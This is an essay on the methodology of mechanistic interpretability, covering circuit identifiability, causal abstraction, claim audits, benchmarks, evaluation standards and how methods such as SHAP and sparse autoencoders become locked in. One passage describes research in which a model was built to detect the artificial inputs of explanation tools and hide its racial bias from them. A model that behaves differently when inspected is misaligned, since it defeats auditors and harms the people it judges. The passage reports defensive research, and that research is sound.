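"The circuit for this task" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to remove the rest of the model. Zeroing parts of GPT-2 tests for everything involved in producing the right name, including whatever makes the model output a name at all. Replacing those parts' activations with their averages leaves that general tendency in place and tests only how the model chooses between names. Both tests are reasonable, but their scores shouldn't be compared with each other. Barez and colleagues mention a newer measure that always lies between 0 and 1, which would make the results tidier, but researchers would still have to decide which question to ask.

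### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Identifiability means the evidence singles out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's usual criteria achieve this. They used a network small enough that they could count the competing explanations. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

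They first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR alone, and found 85 circuits that never made a mistake. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if anything above 0.25 counts as "on", but an AND gate if the cutoff is 0.75. Each choice affects how they can read later neurons, so the possibilities multiply. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

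They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network, as causal abstraction does. They tried only two algorithms, and both fitted the network perfectly, in 159 different ways in total.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the improvement levelled off after four gates.

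These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits that differ by one spare connection are counted separately here, though most people would call them the same explanation. An explanation of a network with two binary inputs also has to fit only four cases, while a language model's behaviour on millions of texts could rule out many more explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may be different but think this needs to be shown. As a partial check, they trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

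Whether it matters that rival explanations fit the same circuit depends on what an explanation is for. Someone who judges interpretability by its usefulness could accept either explanation, provided they agree about everything people care about. Physicists can describe a swinging pendulum in terms of forces or energy, and nobody worries about which description is the true one because both make identical predictions. But two explanations of a circuit that agree on all the test prompts may differ about what the model will do on a new one, which is usually what safety researchers need to know.

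### When any network matches any algorithm

Researchers who use causal abstraction have to find the right activations to swap. They apply a reversible transformation φ to the activations, swap some of the transformed numbers between two runs, and reverse the transformation. Nearly everyone uses a linear φ, which amounts to choosing a set of directions, although the theory doesn't require φ to be linear.

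Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be anything, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task. The proof needs a few further assumptions that are fairly mild for language models, chiefly that no two inputs produce the same activations and that each layer can still lead to any output. The first assumption means φ can in effect treat each input separately. A complicated enough φ can then arrange the activations so that every swap produces the output the algorithm requires, so the perfect match comes from φ rather than from the network's own computation.

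They also showed that this can happen in practice. They tested a simple algorithm for completing sentences with the right name, in which one variable records the order of the names, on several Pythia language models. With a flexible φ, the algorithm matched untrained models with 100% accuracy on sentences that hadn't been used to fit φ, even though untrained models can't complete these sentences at all.

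A flexible transformation φ can also hide real differences between layers. In a small network that compares pairs of objects, the proposed algorithm fit the early layers well and the third layer much worse when φ was linear, which seemed to show where the network did the computation. When φ was flexible, the algorithm fit every layer almost perfectly.

However, one of the algorithms Sutter and colleagues tried on that small network never scored much above 50%, even with the flexible φ. They attribute this to φ not being flexible enough. In the largest Pythia model, a linear φ came close to a perfect match only after the model had been trained. So in this case, at least, causal abstraction with linear transformations does distinguish a trained model from a random one.

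Some features probably aren't linear. Researchers will miss these if they allow only linear transformations, but once they allow more complex ones, they have no principled limit on complexity. People who train probes had the same argument years ago about how complex a probe should be, and never settled it. The best practical answer may be to report the simplest transformation that works and compare it with the simplest one that works on an untrained network.

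### What each experiment allows people to claim

Joshi and colleagues approach the problem by looking at how claims are worded. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", which has three rungs. Claims on each rung need stronger evidence than claims on the rung below. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

1. **Association.** Do the activations help predict refusal? If p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal), one can say that refusal is decodable from this layer. One can't say that the layer computes refusal.
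2. **Intervention.** Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? Researchers replace h with other values, h̃, and compare p(refusal | do(h = h̃)) with p(refusal). The "do" marks a value that they set, not one that they merely observed. A difference shows that this intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that they have found *the* refusal mechanism.
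3. **Counterfactual.** Take one prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded. What change to the activations would have made the model refuse? An answer applies to that run only, unless researchers also have a model of how the relevant variables affect one another.

Researchers can run the same prompt through a neural network again with one activation changed, whereas in medicine nobody can both give the same patient a drug and withhold it. This test shows the effect of the activation, but people usually want to know the effect of a concept. If honest texts in the data also tend to be formal, changing a direction labelled "honesty" may change both, and rerunning the prompt won't show which of them mattered. To find out, researchers would need texts in which honesty and formality vary separately.

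Even an experiment that provides the right level of causal evidence can be consistent with several explanations. For example, patching might show that one set of attention heads is enough to change a model's output, even though patching a different set would have worked just as well.

### An audit of published claims

In an appendix, Joshi and colleagues report a pilot study of how often papers claim more than their evidence supports. It covers 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026, chosen to include the main methods rather than at random. They rated each claim twice, once for what the method can establish and once for what the wording asserts, and recorded a gap whenever the wording rated higher.

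After excluding one purely conceptual claim, they found a gap in 53.5% of the rest, with a confidence interval from about 44% to 63%. Most gaps were of one rung, typically a patching experiment described as having found "the circuit". In 12.4% of cases the gap was two rungs, as when a probe finds some information and the paper says the model "encodes" it. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, 64%, and applied papers the lowest, 35%. The rate was about 53% both in abstracts, where authors have little space, and elsewhere.

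Language models did most of the marking, and they disagreed a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main set of judgments with some human supervision. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then repeated the exercise from fixed instructions. The share of claims in which they found a gap ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large, and Claude Opus 4.5 found gaps in only 41.9% this time. All seven agreed on how strongly a claim was worded in about a third of cases, and their overall agreement on this was below the threshold the team had set in advance. People checked 43 claims from 12 papers against the originals. Agreement between the models would be weak evidence anyway, because they were probably all trained on the same papers.

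The marking rules were also strict. "May encode" counted as "encodes", and "the circuit" counted as a claim that there is only one, though the phrase often means the circuit under discussion. Reclassifying 12 claims that depended on such conventions lowered the rate to 47.0%. Joshi and colleagues warn readers not to treat the figure as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

In the paper's appendix, the instructions for the markers put "encodes" on the highest rung, but the checklist for researchers a few pages later puts "X encodes Y" on the lowest. This inconsistency casts some doubt on the exact percentages, especially for the two-rung gaps. It also supports the paper's argument, because even people writing about precise language didn't classify the word consistently.

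### What the benchmarks reward

Benchmarks could make all this more concrete, since a shared test forces people to commit to a definition of success. But the main ones test different things:

- *MIB* has one track for finding circuits and another for finding the variables of a proposed algorithm. Its circuit track rewards faithfulness, so a ranking depends partly on how the benchmark removes components. Learned directions did best in the variables track.
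- SAEBench compares autoencoders with one another. It rewards good reconstruction and success at tasks such as removing gender bias. As Chanin's audit showed, most of its measures can't reliably tell similar designs apart.
- *AxBench* rewards steering a model towards a given concept. Orgad and colleagues summarise its result as prompting and fine-tuning often doing better than interpretability methods.
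- *RAVEL* tests whether a method can locate the features for a given concept, which it checks by swapping activations.

These results don't contradict one another, but they don't rank the methods either. Prompting does well on *AxBench* but can't be evaluated on *MIB*, because a prompt doesn't identify any part of the network. A higher score on *SAEBench* shows that one autoencoder is better than another, but not whether anyone should use an autoencoder. Interpretability researchers have to agree on which score matters before they can use a benchmark to settle an argument.

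### Three standards and five dimensions

Two proposals from 2026 try to set general standards. Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability could become a way to evaluate models, but only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They give the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. If every doctor in the training data is male, a neuron that makes the output masculine could be responding to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would not. Both explanations fit the training data perfectly. To choose between them, researchers have to predict what the neuron will do when the doctor is a woman.

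Lee and colleagues grade four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

(A concept bottleneck model is a network trained to identify concepts chosen by experts and to base its answer on them, so a doctor can correct a concept and see the answer change.)

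No family meets all three standards, but the grades are judgments made without a scoring procedure, and some are debatable. Lee and colleagues say that a reproducible finding should hold for unfamiliar inputs, and they give probes a clear "yes" on this standard. But Joshi and colleagues list probes among the methods that fail when the data change. DeepMind's probes for harmful requests did extremely well on unfamiliar prompts, so whether the findings hold probably depends on the probe.

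Barez and colleagues offer something closer to a procedure. Their November 2026 survey proposes five dimensions, with formulas for each:

1. Attribution faithfulness is how well a method's importance scores match what happens when researchers intervene on those components.
2. Completeness is how much of the behaviour the explanation covers.
3. Stability is whether the result survives a new random seed, different settings or a paraphrased prompt.
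4. Causal validity is whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
5. Human interpretability is whether people who see the explanation get better at predicting the model or fixing its errors.

Necessity and sufficiency are simple ratios:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the components ÷ normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with only those components ÷ normal performance

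In the tiny network with two routes, node A has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0. Reporting both numbers is clearly better, because either one alone would be misleading about what A does. Barez and colleagues also want researchers to compare their results with random components and to report all five dimensions, not only the favorable ones.

### Are the proposals converging?

Researchers are converging on which checks to run. In their schemes, Lee and colleagues and Barez and colleagues both favour interventions over observation and expect a result to survive reasonable changes. What Lee and colleagues call reproducibility is close to what Barez and colleagues call stability. Both groups value correct predictions, although Barez and colleagues mainly test whether an explanation helps people make them. Joshi and colleagues would agree with most of this. The agreement is less independent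 than it looks, though, because Fazl Barez is an author of both schemes. He is also an author of the paper by Orgad and colleagues, who would judge research by the decisions it leads to.

The vocabulary is not converging. *Interpretability in the Wild* used "faithfulness" for roughly what Barez and colleagues call "sufficiency" in their survey. They use "attribution faithfulness" for something else, and elsewhere they report that people often call a circuit faithful when it is both necessary and sufficient. The meaning of "completeness" has also changed. In 2022 it meant that the circuit and the model react alike when researchers remove more parts, while in the survey it means how much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for. Two papers could therefore both report a complete circuit after running quite different experiments.

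The schemes also don't settle what counts as passing. Barez and colleagues concede that their thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and that running every test could be impractical in large studies. They think a strong method should do well on all five dimensions, but they don't explain how to choose between a stable explanation that nobody understands and a clear one that changes with the random seed. Their advice also varies by method, which is sensible but makes it harder to compare an autoencoder with a circuit.

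The deepest disagreement is over whether a good explanation has to be the only one. Joshi and colleagues would accept a group of explanations that the evidence can't tell apart, as long as researchers describe the group and don't claim more. Méloux and colleagues leave the question open. None of the five dimensions directly measures how many rival explanations would score equally well, although a stability test could reveal some of them. The XOR network would therefore also be a problem for the new scheme, because a researcher could report excellent scores for one of its 85 perfect circuits without knowing about the other 84.

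## The risk of locking in methods before they are validated

Researchers who disagree about what makes an explanation successful can still end up using the same tools. Lock-in occurs when a method persists because people have invested in it, even though a better one may exist. Economists and philosophers of science have modelled two ways a community can settle on the worse option, one where people know how well each option works and one where they have to find out.

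### Early leads that last

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island that gets all its first cars at about the same time and has no rule about which side of the road to use. At first drivers choose at random, but once one side is clearly ahead, everyone else has a strong reason to join it. A dog running into the road on the first day could affect which side wins.

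Arthur's model replaces the drivers with people choosing between two technologies, A and B. They arrive in random order, and each of them chooses once. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but every new user also makes a technology more valuable, for example because its makers learn from experience. For someone who prefers A, the payoffs are

payoff from A = a + r × n(A)

payoff from B = b + r × n(B)

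where a is greater than b, n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of earlier users, and r is the value that each of them adds. This person will choose B anyway if

n(B) − n(A) > (a − b) / r

If a is 10, b is 6 and r is 0.5, the right-hand side is 8, so once B is nine users ahead, even people who prefer A choose B, and the lead can only grow. The same happens in reverse if A gets far enough ahead. One of them will eventually get that far ahead, but nobody can predict which, and it need not be the better technology.

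Arthur (1989) concludes in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that standard taxes or subsidies can't easily change which technology becomes locked in. Expectations can make lock-in worse, since people have a reason to choose whatever they think others will choose later.

An interpretability method plausibly becomes more attractive as more people use it, because someone writes a software library and a tutorial for it, reviewers learn to recognise it, and new results become easier to compare with old ones. But in Arthur's model, lock-in happens easily because everyone chooses once and never switches, whereas a researcher can run a probe and train an autoencoder on the same day. The model therefore fits a company that has built a method into a product better than it fits a research group.

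### When one bad result convinces everyone

Suppose ten groups can use an established method, which they know succeeds 50% of the time, or a new one, which actually succeeds 55% of the time. They will drop the new method if it succeeds fewer than five times in ten attempts. The chance of this is

P(fewer than 5) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.26

where the sum runs over k from 0 to 4 successes, and C(10, k) is the number of ways to get k successes in ten attempts. If one group runs the trial and the others trust it, there is a 26% chance that all ten will abandon the better method. If each group runs its own trial and ignores the others, two or three will typically abandon it, but all ten will do so only about 1.5 times in a million. The remaining groups will keep collecting evidence that could win the others back.

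Pooling the data helps, but not enough to match this. If all ten groups run the trial and combine their 100 attempts, the total still falls below 50 about 13% of the time, and then all ten groups give up.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman explored this problem with simulations, most fully in 2010. Each simulated scientist uses whichever method currently looks better and learns from colleagues' results. A method that nobody uses produces no new evidence, so a community that drops the better method may never discover its mistake. Zollman found that communities in which everyone saw all the results agreed sooner, but communities arranged in a ring, where each scientist saw only two neighbours' results, were more likely to agree on the better method. Stubborn scientists could also keep the better method from being abandoned. But when scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected, they often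 failed to agree at all, so the diversity of methods has to end at some point.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran simulations of this kind with different parameters and found that the benefit of poor communication is easily lost. Zollman had compared two methods whose success rates differed by a tenth of a percentage point. With ten scientists making 1,000 attempts each per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in larger communities. With 100 scientists, the ring always found the better method and the fully connected community found it 99.12% of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected community.

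For example, if each of the ten groups makes 100 attempts instead of ten, the pooled score has less than a 0.1% chance of falling below half, and the groups no longer gain much by ignoring one another.

The historical evidence for Zollman's effect is also weaker than it once looked. Zollman's example was research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a prominent American gastroenterologist, Eddy Palmer, reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 people, but he had used a stain unsuitable for detecting them. According to the usual story, his report persuaded researchers to stop looking for a bacterial cause, which two Australian doctors discovered about thirty years later. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021), Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned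 bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 mentioned acid. Most of these researchers had already abandoned the bacterial theory, so Palmer's study could hardly have caused its rejection. Radomski and colleagues think other examples will be hard to find, because a widely read mistake attracts more critics and a premature rejection usually leads to controversy.

Rosenstock and colleagues found that the effect survives under conditions similar to those in mechanistic interpretability, a small field where many studies use few models and rival methods often get similar scores. But these simulations assume that scientists can tell whether a trial succeeded. A method that gives plausible explanations of random networks would appear to succeed nearly every time, and changing how researchers communicate wouldn't correct that.

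### Canons, packages and benchmarks

Better evidence shows that large fields become slow to change. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They compared each field's 50 most-cited papers in one year with those in the next. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.25 in a field publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one publishing 100,000. The share of new papers that disrupted earlier work, rather than building on it, was 49% in the smaller field and 13% in the larger one.

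They suggest two reasons. Readers with too many papers to follow judge new work by how it relates to famous work, which encourages authors to stay close to the famous work. New ideas also arrive so quickly that they compete for attention, and none has time to spread.

A stable canon may also be a good one, though. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans can't rule out that a small field may explore until it finds a fruitful canon, which then helps the field grow, although field size still has an effect after they control for time. Mechanistic interpretability is far smaller than the fields with the most rigid canons, but it is growing fast, and newcomers will need some way to decide what to read.

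Researchers may choose whichever methods are easiest to use. Fujimura (1988), in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, studied how a new approach spread through cancer research in the United States. Laboratories adopted a standardised package that combined recombinant DNA tools with the theory that certain genes, called oncogenes, cause cancer. The package was easy to move between laboratories, so it connected previously separate lines of research.

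Superposition and sparse autoencoders pair a theory with a tool, as oncogene research did. People can use sparse autoencoders without accepting superposition, but they will probably start talking about "features" as if a network contained a definite number of them. The comparison isn't entirely discouraging, because oncogenes are real and drugs that target them work. An approach that spreads because it is convenient can still turn out to be right.

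AI research itself has gone through something more extreme. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the field's history from 1956 to 2021 through interviews, archives and publication data. Early researchers had many theories of intelligence but no agreed way to compare them. The field split into hostile camps, and its projects disappointed funders, who withdrew their money in the 1980s. The US government then pushed researchers towards benchmarks, which ranked systems by their accuracy on a set task, so researchers no longer had to settle what intelligence was.

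Benchmarks helped speed up progress, but they also narrowed the field. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than its rivals'. Its design resembled that of a 1989 network, but it was much larger and was trained on graphics chips. Research on neural networks then grew rapidly, while work on other approaches stagnated. The safest way for a researcher to get a better score was to modify the leading method. Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture" and argue that the field gave up other values, including explainability, for accuracy. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that benchmarks and neural networks reinforced each other, since networks are too opaque to judge in other ways.

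Neural networks have since achieved so much that this hardly looks like lock-in to an inferior method. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts much of the case against benchmarks but says they have undeniably driven progress. In the image contest, people had labelled the pictures, so a high score meant that a system was usually right about what was in them. Interpretability lacks this advantage. If its researchers all competed to raise a score that random networks can also achieve, they would narrow the range of methods in the field without making much progress.

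### How LIME and SHAP became standard

LIME and SHAP, the best-known tools of explainable AI, are the closest interpretability has to a completed case of early adoption. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's answers, and fits a simple formula to them. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players.

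Suppose a lending model gives the average applicant 40 points. For one applicant, knowing only the income would raise the score to 60, knowing only the postcode would raise it to 50, and knowing both raises it to 80. Income adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 25. The postcode's share, calculated the same way, is 15, and the two shares add up to the 40 extra points.

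The weakness is in the words "knowing only", because a lending model needs a value for every input. The software has to fill in the missing postcode, typically with values from other applicants. This can create implausible applicants, and the explanation then depends partly on how the model treats them.

In November 2019 Dylan Slack and colleagues, in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest developer could hide a model's bias from both explanation methods. They built a model that judged real people by race but switched to a harmless factor whenever it detected the artificial inputs these methods use. The explanations often pointed to the harmless factor. Sameer Singh, one of LIME's inventors, was on the team.

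Google's cloud service began offering explanations based on Shapley values the same month, and Amazon's added SHAP about a year later. For a 2020 paper, Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations and found that companies mostly used explanations to help their own engineers debug models. Also in 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues reported that data scientists often trusted such tools too much, and that few of those they studied could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

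A more fundamental criticism came in 2024, when Blair Bilodeau and colleagues published a proof that, for broad classes of models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at some basic questions, such as whether raising an input slightly would raise the output. Koch and Peterson cite this proof in a footnote and still list SHAP among the field's most commonly used methods.

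Regulated industries had also become interested in explanation tools. Lenders, for example, have to give reasons when they refuse credit. In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that the explanations these tools produce only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. The warning suggests that some lenders were already relying on the tools, or that the regulator expected them to.

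So companies adopted the methods before researchers understood their limits, and kept them afterwards. Whether this is lock-in depends on whether users had a better option. For debugging, they may not have had one. An engineer has no reason to manipulate SHAP's scores, and even a rough score can reveal that a model is using a variable it shouldn't. Lenders do have a strong alternative. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to read, which are often about as accurate on the kind of data lenders use. A lender that keeps a complicated model because software can produce a reason for each refusal looks much more like one of Arthur's late adopters.

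### Whether sparse autoencoders show lock-in

Sparse autoencoders went from a promising result to a large shared investment in less than a year. Anthropic published its first major results in October 2023. By the summer of 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had each trained autoencoders with millions of latents on a commercial model. At the end of July, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Training them took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

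In Arthur's model, these conditions can lead to lock-in. An outsider could download a finished autoencoder in minutes, while testing a rival method meant building everything. SAEBench also gave people a reason to improve autoencoders rather than replace them.

In March 2025, eight months after the release of Gemma Scope, DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from using autoencoders to detect harmful requests and announced that it would put less work into them. Several of the people responsible had worked on Gemma Scope, and researchers who are locked into a method don't usually criticise their own work on it. The shared tools also helped critics. Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma Scope's autoencoders in their comparison with simpler probes, so they didn't have to train their own.

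Autoencoders still have momentum in places. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a larger collection for its Gemma 3 models, the same month its interpretability team announced its turn to pragmatic work. Most of the new teaching materials from 2026 still include autoencoders. This could be habit, or it could be a reasonable judgment that autoencoders are good for suggesting hypotheses, which even their critics often accept.

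The controls came later than they could have. Marks pointed out that researchers had already run the experiment with random networks several times before it started an argument in 2025. Companies might have planned differently if those results had been easy to find before they spent so much. The problem here was too little communication, whereas Zollman's simulations show that too much can also cause harm.

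Zollman's warning may apply better to what happened next. DeepMind's test covered one kind of task, and Marks and others had reasonable objections to it. A small field that adopts a method because a few prominent researchers use it could drop the method just as quickly when they do, before anyone has worked out what it is still useful for. That hasn't happened so far, since researchers have continued to test and modify autoencoders. On balance, the field seems to have spent too much effort on a fashionable method but was able to correct course.

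### Laws, audits and monitors

A research group can quickly drop a method by changing its plans, but a mistake in the method would be harder to correct once other people had built the method into their procedures.

Laws mostly avoid naming methods. The EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role, without specifying how to produce one. The danger lies in how companies comply. They will ask which explanations satisfy the rule, consultants and auditors will give them a list, and each company that passes an audit with SHAP scores will make SHAP a safer choice for the next. A better method would then have to improve on SHAP by enough to justify new software, new paperwork and the risk of being the first to try it.

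*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* says that no guideline should be the definitive test of a study's quality, because passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Keeping guidelines open to revision would probably work for researchers, but an auditor who has to sign a report on a particular day needs a fixed version, and will tend to keep using it after the guidelines have been revised.

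Production monitors, such as those Anthropic runs, become harder to replace for a different reason. Engineers choose an alarm threshold, learn which alarms they can ignore, and compare this month's figures with last month's. If they replace the monitor, they have to start over. But the company doesn't need a regulator's permission to change its monitor, and it has a strong incentive to do so after the monitor misses a serious incident. A weak monitor is a worse problem when no one has another way to discover what it misses, because then no one has reason to question it.

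### What waiting costs

The field shouldn't put off setting standards until it has validated its methods. Companies adopted LIME and SHAP without any official standard, and the tools became one by default. If researchers don't say what conclusions a method can support, people will judge that by how popular the method is.

Researchers also accumulate results that nobody can compare, as they already do with faithfulness scores for circuits. Neuroscience has had a similar problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2020 study in which 70 teams analysed the same brain scans, no two in quite the same way, and reached different conclusions.

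Researchers also repeat one another's mistakes when warnings about a method stay buried in online discussions. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* mentions Second Look Research, a group that aims to replicate interpretability and safety studies and publish the results in one place.

The most serious harm from delaying agreement on methods falls on people who have to act now. Developers release new models every few months, and someone has to decide whether each one is safe enough. If interpretability researchers offer no agreed way to judge claims about a model's internals, the people deciding will either ignore such claims or believe the most confident ones. Letting every school keep its own standards indefinitely is also risky, because in the early history of AI, funders eventually lost patience and imposed theirs.

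### Safeguards and the evidence for them

An expiry date would force people to renew a guideline instead of just allowing them to revise it. Without one, even a rule meant to be temporary can persist, as the French chemistry syllabus of 1852 did for decades. In 2001 Paul Shekelle and colleagues checked 17 American clinical guidelines, estimated that half would be out of date within about six years, and recommended reviewing guidelines every three years. Interpretability changes much faster than medicine, so a year might suit any rule that names a method, while rules about what to report could last longer. Nobody seems to have tested whether expiry dates prevent lock-in, and a busy committee could renew an old rule without reading it.

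Null controls have much better support, since they have already exposed weak claims about probes and other methods. But a rule that only requires a null control is too vague. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that researchers can randomise the whole network, reset a single block or use a partly trained version, and that each comparison answers a different question. For example, testing whether training put a concept in the network requires a different control from testing whether the concept was already present in the words.

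Controls can also be wrong. After the dead salmon study, neuroscientists had good reason to use software that corrected for running many tests at once. In 2016 Anders Eklund and colleagues tested three popular packages on scans of resting people, analyzing the scans as if the people had been doing a task. The software should have reported a false finding about 5% of the time, but with some common settings it did so up to 70% of the time. Many researchers had followed accepted practice, and it took another null control to show that the practice was faulty. Anyone who requires a control should therefore first test it on cases with known answers, and retest it when the methods change.

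Another safeguard is to demand more evidence before adopting or dropping a method. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer this to restricting communication, because researchers can still use everyone's data. In the example with success rates of 55% and 50%, ten attempts give a misleading result 26% of the time, while 500 do so only about 1% of the time. For interpretability, this would mean testing a method on many models and tasks before a company standardises it or a leading group declares it a failure. More testing only helps if the result of each attempt is reliable, so it can't replace null controls.

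Funding rival methods has the widest theoretical support and the least direct evidence. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many factors that help groups solve problems, from individual inertia to sparse social networks, work by keeping several solutions in use for a while. Rosenstock and colleagues mention an experiment in which less connected groups of people seemed to do better at finding high payoffs when the search was hard. Neither shows that a funder can pick the right rivals. Chu and Evans suggest that universities should reward fewer, more original papers, but they haven't tested whether this would make a field's canon less entrenched.

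Interpretability's own recent history is the best argument for spreading the money. When confidence in autoencoders fell, parameter decomposition and the study of single neurons were ready as alternatives because a few people had kept working on unfashionable ideas. Neither is certain to succeed, and Zollman's simulations suggest that permanently supporting every school would also be a mistake. A funder could back several programmes for a fixed period, require them all to run the same null controls, and pay a separate team to check the results.
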